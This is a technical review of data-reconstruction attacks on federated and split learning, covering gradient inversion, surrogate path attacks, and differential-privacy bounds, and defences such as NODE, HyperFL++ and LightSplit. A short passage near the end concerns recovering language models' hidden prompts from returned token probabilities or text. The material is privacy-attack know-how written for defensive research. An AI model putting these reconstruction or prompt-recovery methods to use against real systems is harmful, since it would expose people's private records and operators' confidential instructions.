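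Guo and colleagues' third category is analytic attacks, which calculate the input directly. They tested two that require a malicious server. One inserts an extra layer into the model and recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even when all 64 were in one batch. The other alters the weights so that one image dominates the gradient, and it worked better on trained networks than on untrained ones. They consider analytic attacks impractical because a client can detect both by inspecting the model. That objection doesn't apply to SPEAR, an analytic attack that had already recovered whole batches exactly without tampering with the model.

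### Why several local steps hide the gradient

In FedAvg, a client takes $T$ steps before it replies. If each step used all the client's images, the server would receive

$$\theta_0-\theta_T=\eta\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta_\tau}(x),y)$$

The server has the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the final weights $\theta_T$, but not the intermediate weights at which the client computed every gradient after the first.

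Suppose the client trains the one-unit model for two steps on the record $(2,3)$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The bias gradient is $-0.731$ in the first step and $-0.494$ in the second, because the first step improves the model. The server can work out the average gradient, which is $-0.613$ for the bias and $(-1.225,-1.838)$ for the weights. No record produces this gradient at the starting weights, so a search that uses those weights can't find an exact match.

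Division still gives $(2,3)$, because the weight gradient in both steps is the record multiplied by the bias gradient, so the totals have the same ratio. The same is true of any fully connected first layer with a bias, after any number of plain gradient steps on one record. With several records, division gives an affine combination of them, as it does after a single step. To separate the records, the server would have to know how much each one contributed, and that depends on the hidden weights.

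Guo and colleagues tested the cosine attack on FedAvg updates for CIFAR-100. When the server treated the update as a single gradient, the reconstructions scored 10.5 to 11.6 dB. When it used the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes to replay the training on its candidate images, they scored 11.5 to 15.2 dB. A plain grey image scores about 12 dB on similar photographs. Guo and colleagues concluded that practical FedAvg resists this kind of attack.

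### Approximating the hidden path

Surrogate attacks avoid replaying the training. SME, from 2023, looks for a single point on the straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ at which the candidate images' gradient has the same direction as the whole update. The attacker adjusts the point and the images together. NL-SME, from 2025, replaces the line with a curve:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_0+2t(1-t)P+t^2\theta_T$$

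Here $P$ is another set of weights, which the attacker adjusts to bend the path.

Both methods still use the gradient at one point, although the update is a sum over many. Each entry of the gradient may equal its average somewhere on the path, but different entries do so at different points. In October 2026, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, proposed PI-SME, which takes a weighted average of the gradients at seven points on the curve:

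$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{7}c_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta(t_i)}(\hat x),y)$$

The positions $t_i$ and weights $c_i$ come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard way to estimate an integral from a few points. The attacker then adjusts the images and the curve until $G$ points in the same direction as the update.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested the idea using the real images and the client's real path. Even the best single point on that path had a cosine mismatch of 0.0242 with the total update after 100 steps. Using two points on a fitted curve reduced the mismatch to 0.0079. The best single point was 44% of the way along the path with 100 steps and 71% with 250, so no fixed position would suit both.

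The table gives PSNR in decibels for attacks on colour photographs from CIFAR-100 and handwritten characters from FEMNIST. The attacker recovers the labels from the update to the last layer.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine search | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| DGGI (uses an image generator) | 19.9 | 18.6 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
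| SME | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| NL-SME | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| PI-SME | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

The cosine search did about as badly here as in Guo and colleagues' tests, but the surrogate attacks recovered good images from the same updates. So local steps defeat the cosine search, but on these networks the updates still contain enough information to reconstruct the images. Longer training reduced reconstruction quality, by more than 3 dB for PI-SME on CIFAR-100. Having fewer classes in the client's data also reduced quality, though PI-SME lost less than the other attacks. Its lead over NL-SME grew from 0.8 to 4.2 dB when the number of classes fell from 100 to ten.

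All these networks had only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Nobody has shown that a surrogate attack works on the deeper networks in the audits, where gradient matching fails after a single step. The closest evidence concerns vision transformers with LoRA updates. Badiya and colleagues had each client take between two and eight steps on 16 small images. The generator-based GIAS attack improved as the number of steps grew, but the model had added positional embeddings that the server had chosen to help the attack, so the result is weak evidence about unmodified transformers.

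Local steps also weaken exact methods but don't always stop them. In *No More Guessing* (2026), Diana, Xu and colleagues tried to recover people's records from census income data. They let the server control the model over several rounds, so it would do better than a server that only observes. With several local steps, their attack still recovered at least a quarter of the records perfectly in every setting, and over half in most.

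### Whether the audits and the new attacks conflict

In the September 2026 peeling attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, a passive server recovered nearly all the photographs in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Valadi and colleagues, however, found that five modern ImageNet classifiers revealed little or nothing about a single photograph. Both results can be correct because the networks differ in their first layer.

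Peeling needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU. A standard ResNet begins with a convolution, which mixes the parts of one image much as a batch mixes several records. For an exact method, a single $224\times224$ photograph is therefore like a batch of 12,544 overlapping patches. ViT-B/16 splits a photograph into 196 patches and has no ReLU after its first layer, so peeling has no inactive units to exploit.

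The September experiments also used random weights, 64-bit arithmetic and one local step, so they don't show that a server could recover ImageNet batches from the classifiers people actually train on ImageNet. Like SPEAR, though, they show that an analytic attack doesn't need a malicious server.

The distinction matters most for data other than images, since models for tables of medical or financial records often begin with a fully connected layer. The peeling attack recovered everything in batches of 64 phone-sensor records. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model together to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded in 2023 that the model's weights could expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The audits of image classifiers wouldn't have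 settled that case, because the providers used tabular data.

### Auditing prediction and code attacks

Researchers have examined the assumptions behind attacks on predictions and codes less thoroughly than those behind gradient attacks. The most useful check would be the one that exposed GGL. An auditor would replace the message with noise or an unrelated person's message, and leave the attacker's generator and auxiliary data unchanged. Only the improvement over this control measures what the message revealed. Hoefler and colleagues ran this control for codes by sending random positions, but most face-reconstruction papers don't report one.

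For predictions, the audit would also need auxiliary photographs from a different collection, a realistic query limit, and probabilities rounded as they might be in a real service. Targets should be chosen at random, and results for the most exposed people should be reported separately. Class-reconstruction scores depend heavily on which classifier judges the reconstructions, so the audit would need several judges, including people.

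The strongest split-learning attacks reconstructed small images or faces from the codes of small convolutional networks, so an auditor would have to repeat them on full-size photographs and on the architectures where gradient matching failed. In these tests, the server should not have access to the client's weights or architecture, or to auxiliary images framed like the private ones. Large batches and extra local steps would probably protect codes much less than gradients, because the client sends a separate code for every record at every step.

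The feasibility probe would need little change to work on codes. The auditor would follow the same path from noise to the private image, but measure the distance between codes instead of between gradients. If the attacker doesn't have the client's real layers, the auditor would use a substitute for them. Class reconstruction has no single private image at the end of the path, so the auditor would have to repeat the probe with many photographs of the same person.

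## Defences for each channel, and what deployed systems do

Most defences alter one message so that existing attacks fail on it. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees, so its guarantee also holds against attacks not yet invented. It often reduces accuracy substantially, so researchers keep proposing defences that reduce it less. Several of these failed once attackers adapted to them.

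### Differential privacy

A randomised training procedure $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the result would have been almost as likely if one record were replaced. The term $\delta$ allows for a small probability of a larger leak. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, replacing one record can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

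The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. In each step, the developer computes a separate gradient $g_k$ for each of $B$ records and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$. They then add the gradients together, add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divide by the batch size:

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{k=1}^{B} g_k\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

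Clipping at $C=1$ scales the gradient $(3,4)$, which has length 5, down to $(0.6,0.8)$. This limits how far any one record can move the sum, so a fixed amount of noise can hide that record's contribution. Each step leaks a little more, so longer training needs more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee still holds after any later processing. If an attacker runs an inversion algorithm $f$ on the result of training, the output of $f$ falls in $S$ exactly when the result falls in the set that $f$ maps into $S$, and the inequality already holds for that set. If a noisy gradient satisfies differential privacy, so do the weights computed from it, the model's predictions on public inputs, and any picture an attacker reconstructs from them.

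However, noise protects only what is computed after the developer adds it. A server that collects clients' gradients and then adds noise can publish a private model, but it still receives the gradients without noise. To protect themselves from the server, clients must add the noise before sending their gradients. With secure aggregation, each client can add just a small share. If 1,000 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 10. Without secure aggregation, each message needs enough noise to protect it on its own.

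Private training also does not protect a new input submitted for a prediction, because that input was never in the training data. In vertical federated learning, the bank can still solve for a customer's features from the returned probabilities. Inputs are equally exposed when a phone sends their codes to a server.

Differential privacy for single photographs may do little against class reconstruction in face recognisers, because they are trained on several photographs of each person. If $\varepsilon=1$ for one photograph, the guarantee for 20 photographs of the same person is only $\varepsilon=20$, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. Developers can treat everything one person contributed as a single record, but this requires more noise.

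### Bounds on reconstruction

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studied an attacker who has a finished model's weights and knows every training record except one. If the model is a logistic regression, this attacker can recover the missing record exactly. At the lowest possible training loss, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient is the negative of the sum of the others. The attacker can compute this gradient without any client having sent it, then divide its weight entries by its bias entry to get the record.

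To attack neural networks, Balle and colleagues trained a second network that turns a model's weights into the missing image. It recovered recognisable photographs from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 55,000 weights, and did much better when the attacker knew the classifier's initial weights. DP-SGD stopped this attack even with values of $\varepsilon$ far too large to prevent membership inference.

The definition of differential privacy explains why. Take $\delta=0$, and suppose that someone without access to the model could guess the missing record with a probability of at most $\kappa$. If the developer had trained on an unrelated record instead, the attacker could do no better than $\kappa$. Training on the real record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so

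$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$$

For example, if $\varepsilon=4$ and the record is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, the attacker's chance of recovering it rises from one in a million to at most 55 in a million. But an attacker who only has to choose between two candidates could still be right up to 98% of the time.

The number of possible records usually grows exponentially with the number of unknown values, $d$. Balle and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, differential privacy prevents reconstruction as long as $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $d$. But if the attacker has already narrowed the record down to ten photographs, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the bound at $\varepsilon=4$ is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

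In 2023, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle derived a tighter bound for DP-SGD and an attack that comes close to it. But $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't determine the risk. In *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that two DP-SGD runs with the same $\varepsilon$ but different batch sizes can have different rates of successful reconstruction.

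Tan and colleagues instead limit the mutual information between the private data $X$ and the messages $W$. They proved that, for data with $d$ values, any reconstruction $\hat X$ has an error of at least

$$\frac{\mathbb E\lVert X-\hat X(W)\rVert^2}{d}\ \ge\ \frac{e^{2h(X)/d}}{2\pi e}\,e^{-2I(X;W)/d}$$

where $h(X)$ is the entropy of the data. If the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph were independent and normally distributed, an attacker would need at least 1,536 bits to halve the error. Real photographs are much more predictable, so fewer bits could be enough. The leak also adds up over training, which is why Tan and colleagues limit both the information sent in each round and the number of rounds.

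Tan and colleagues say that differential privacy cannot defend against reconstruction, but they mean an attacker who reconstructs the distribution of a client's whole dataset. Differential privacy hides the effect of one record and leaves visible what thousands of records have in common. Their claim does not contradict Balle and colleagues, whose bound holds against any attack that tries to reconstruct a single record.

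### Defences for gradients

Clients can disguise a gradient with little computation by sending only its largest entries (pruning), sending only the sign of each entry, or adding noise without clipping. Wu and colleagues tested all three against their trained inverter. The attacker adapts the inverter to each defence by applying that defence to the gradients of their own auxiliary images and training on the results. The table gives mean squared errors for single CIFAR-10 images on LeNet.

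| Defence | Cosine search | GIAS | Adapted inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

A plain grey image has an error of about 0.064, so the defences mostly defeated the two older attacks. The adapted inverter still recovered the images. Even with only 500 auxiliary images, it beat both older attacks under every defence.

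An inverter that has learned which combinations of gradient entries matter can average away much of the noise, because the noise points in a random direction. This works even though the noise is large, with a total length of about 12 across LeNet's 15,000 weights. Noise without clipping also doesn't provide differential privacy, since a large enough gradient will still stand out.

Text gave similar results. The inverter recovered 62% of the tokens from a BERT classifier's gradient without a defence, and between 54% and 64% with one. TAG, an older search-based attack, never exceeded 9% on BERT. On a small language model, sending only the gradient's signs raised TAG's accuracy from 74% to 100%. Wu and colleagues suggest that matching the signs happened to be a better objective than the one designed for full gradients. They used batches of one or four images and single pieces of text, so larger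 batches might be safer.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) proposed a defence called NODE. The client adds noise at right angles to the gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. A setting $\alpha$ fixes the cosine between the true gradient and the message the client sends, so at $\alpha=0.1$ the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. Gradients shrink during training, so noise of a fixed size eventually becomes much larger than the gradients. NODE's noise shrinks with them, so the model can keep learning.

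Ren and Zhang tested NODE on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make it especially easy to attack. The table shows the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the structural similarity (SSIM) of reconstructions by two attacks. Soteria is an earlier defence that masks part of the last layer's gradient.

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Cosine search | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.470 | 0.987 |
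| Pruning (rate 0.9) | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.851 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.421 | 0.944 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.046 | 0.293 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.189 | 0.412 |
| NODE, $\alpha=0.2$ | 90.3% | 0.031 | 0.242 |
| NODE, $\alpha=0.1$ | 89.3% | 0.030 | 0.079 |

Pruning seems to work very well against the cosine search but barely works against CI-Net, which uses an image generator. On chest X-rays, the pruning defence Soteria cut the cosine search's SSIM from 0.333 to 0.037, while CI-Net scored 0.962 with Soteria and 0.951 without it.

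NODE did well against both attacks, but neither was designed to exploit its weaknesses. At $\alpha=0.1$, the message is always exactly ten times as long as the true gradient. Gradients of length 3 and 4 produce messages of length 30 and 40, so the server can recover the true length. Ren and Zhang's theorem that NODE has the same differential-privacy budget as DP-SGD cannot be right, because differential privacy with a small $\delta$ rules out any result that is certain with one dataset and impossible with another.

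The gradient's direction survives as well. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.0003 with any fixed one. The server can compute the cosine between the message and the gradient of a candidate set of images, then multiply it by ten. This estimates the cosine between the candidate gradient and the true gradient to within about 0.003, which is accurate enough to confirm a correct guess. A search might still fail to find the images, but NODE needs testing against an inverter trained on its own messages.

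Another defence from November 2026, HyperFL++, changes what clients share (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*). Each client has a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a private vector and generates all the classifier's layers except the last. The client shares the hypernetwork's weights but keeps the vector and the last layer private.

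On single CIFAR-10 images, the cosine search scored 16.2 dB against ordinary FedAvg, 8.3 dB against HyperFL++ and 7.9 dB against FedAvg with differential privacy. With 20 clients and $\varepsilon=4$, differential privacy reduced the model's accuracy from 70% to 29%. Two more refined private methods reached 51% and 52%. These losses are so large partly because the clients added noise before sending anything to the server. HyperFL++ was more accurate than FedAvg in most tests, but personalised models with no defence were too, so the gain probably comes from fitting a separate model to each client.

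Guo, Huang and colleagues argue that the server can't invert the message without the private vector and the last layer. Servers in split learning also lack the client's layers, but attacks such as FORA and SDAR build substitutes for them. The hypernetwork may also reveal more than its designers expect, because its last layer is fully connected. Without compression, that layer's gradient after one training step is the product of its input and the gradient of the weights it generates. The server could separate the two, much as it recovers a record by division. HyperFL++ compresses the hypernetwork and trains for several local steps, which would make the separation harder, but a failed cosine search doesn't show that it is impossible.

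Secure aggregation barely reduces accuracy, because the server still receives the correct sum. It protects individuals only if their data can't be inferred from that sum. The attack of Shrikanth and colleagues works from the sum alone but fails once clients add noise, so it makes sense to combine secure aggregation with noise.

### Defences for predictions

Rounding a model's probabilities can only remove information, but the effect depends on how coarse the rounding is. In the earlier example of a bank and an online shop, the bank used the probabilities 0.153, 0.340 and 0.507 to calculate that a customer's features were 0.6 and 0.2. If the coordinator rounds the probabilities to two decimal places, the bank gets 0.61 and 0.21, and if it rounds them to one, the bank gets 0.46 and −0.05. Rounding should do more to protect the prompts of language models, since inverters rely on the tiny probabilities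 of thousands of unlikely tokens, most of which would round to zero.

Returning only a label is a more extreme form of rounding. LOKT works well from labels alone but much worse with few queries, so limiting queries may protect a model more than hiding probabilities does.

In logit-sharing federated learning, clients can alter the logits they send. FedLP, a defence by Wan and colleagues, adds one random number to one class's logit for every public image. The client chooses the class for which this would most disrupt a server training a copy of the client's model. On handwritten characters, when FedLP and ordinary noise both held the copy's accuracy to 70%, FedLP reduced the client's accuracy by about eight percentage points less.

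FedLP makes the copy less accurate mainly by reducing accuracy overall, including that of the client's own model. On house-number recognition, with unrelated public images, FedLP held the copy to 61% accuracy but lowered the client's own model by 12 points, to about 59%. Other defences had the same drawback. With Gaussian noise on the logits, the client's model reached 65.9% and the copy 65.6%. When clients sent their logits only once, the figures were 63.4% and 62.5%.

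A server that knows about FedLP could also try to undo it. The client adds the same number to one class's logit for every image, which shifts that class's average logit by the same number. The server could estimate the shift by comparing the averages with those from earlier rounds, then subtract it. The accuracy of a stolen model is also only an indirect measure of privacy, because it doesn't show how well an attacker could use the copy to reconstruct someone's data.

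### Defences for intermediate codes

Keeping more layers on the client and adding noise to the codes both reduce the leak, but the SDAR and BiSR attacks showed that neither prevents it completely.

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the code with a fixed random projection. The client multiplies a code $h$ of, say, 4,096 numbers by a matrix $R^\top$ and sends the resulting 512 numbers. The server knows $R$ and can map them back to $RR^\top h$, but it cannot recover the parts of the code that the projection removed. The projection also doesn't expose the positions of the strongest features, which revealed a lot about images in Hoefler and colleagues' experiments. During training, an optional penalty pulls the codes of each class towards their average, so that they reveal less about individual images.

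The table shows how well SDAR reconstructed CIFAR-10 images when the client sent an eighth as many numbers. The alternative is an ordinary compression layer that the client trains along with the model.

| What the client sends | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 0.832 | 21.2 dB |
| Trained compression | 0.678 | 17.3 dB |
| LightSplit, no penalty | 0.524 | 17.9 dB |
| LightSplit, penalty 0.01 | 0.374 | 15.8 dB |
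| LightSplit, penalty 0.1 | 0.527 | 17.2 dB |

LightSplit clearly reduced SSIM, but without the penalty it did slightly worse than ordinary compression on PSNR. Increasing the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the reconstructions on both measures.

Without the penalty, LightSplit reduced the model's accuracy by 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and by 5% to 14% on CIFAR-100, relative to sending whole codes. The larger reductions came mostly with stronger compression. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly when clients shared their first layers. When each client had its own first layers, a penalty of 0.01 cut accuracy by a third in one version of LightSplit and by 70% in the other.

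Cihangiroglu and colleagues also report that LightSplit raised UnSplit's error by 27% on handwritten digits. This is weak evidence of protection. UnSplit returned completely black images, and its error was the same at every compression level and with five other random projections. The search had evidently collapsed, so we can infer little from its error about what the codes contained.

The paper gives no formal guarantee and describes two limits. An attacker with a good image generator may be able to recover an image from far fewer numbers than the original code contains. The server can also still learn what an average member of each class looks like, which for a face recogniser means learning what a particular person looks like.

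Labels need a different defence, because they leak through the derivatives that the label owner returns. Li and colleagues argue that differential privacy doesn't fit this case. It normally hides one record's contribution to an aggregate, but here each derivative belongs to a user whom the feature owner can identify. A stricter form, local differential privacy, covers single messages but usually needs much more noise.

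Their method, Marvell, searches for the noise that leaves the best possible attacker with the least information about the labels. In the earlier advertising example, every derivative was a multiple of $(0.5,1)$, so the derivatives lay on a line with buyers at one end and non-buyers at the other. Noise along that line helps to hide the label, while noise at right angles to it only disturbs training. Ordinary Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so in a code of 100 numbers most of it would fall in directions that don't help to hide the label. Li and colleagues report that Marvell balances privacy and accuracy better than simpler kinds of noise.

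### Deployed systems

Google announced a new federated learning system on 2 October 2026. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, outsiders can verify its privacy guarantees. The system also moves computation from users' devices to the server, which makes training faster and more accurate and allows more devices to take part.

The new system relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading the data inside. Outsiders can verify which program is running there. This could keep a curious server operator from seeing gradients before noise is added to them. If the verified program adds the noise before it releases anything, the operator sees only the noisy result. Whether devices send gradients, codes or raw data then matters much less, provided that the hardware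 is secure and the program is correct.

A language-model service can choose to return only a few token probabilities, or none. Nazir and colleagues needed thousands of log-ratios to determine a model's last hidden state, far more than a list of the 20 most probable tokens provides. Users would still see the text, however, and an attacker can sometimes recover a hidden prompt exactly from it. Operators should therefore not put anything in a hidden prompt that would do harm if a user read it.

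Regulators may act on a plausible risk without waiting for an attack, as Sweden's privacy regulator did with the two healthcare providers.

Incident records can't show how common inversion is, because an honest-but-curious party leaves no trace in the protocol. A server that stores gradients and inverts them a year later sends the same messages as one that deletes them immediately. Even if no cases were reported, that would be weak evidence that deployed systems are safe.
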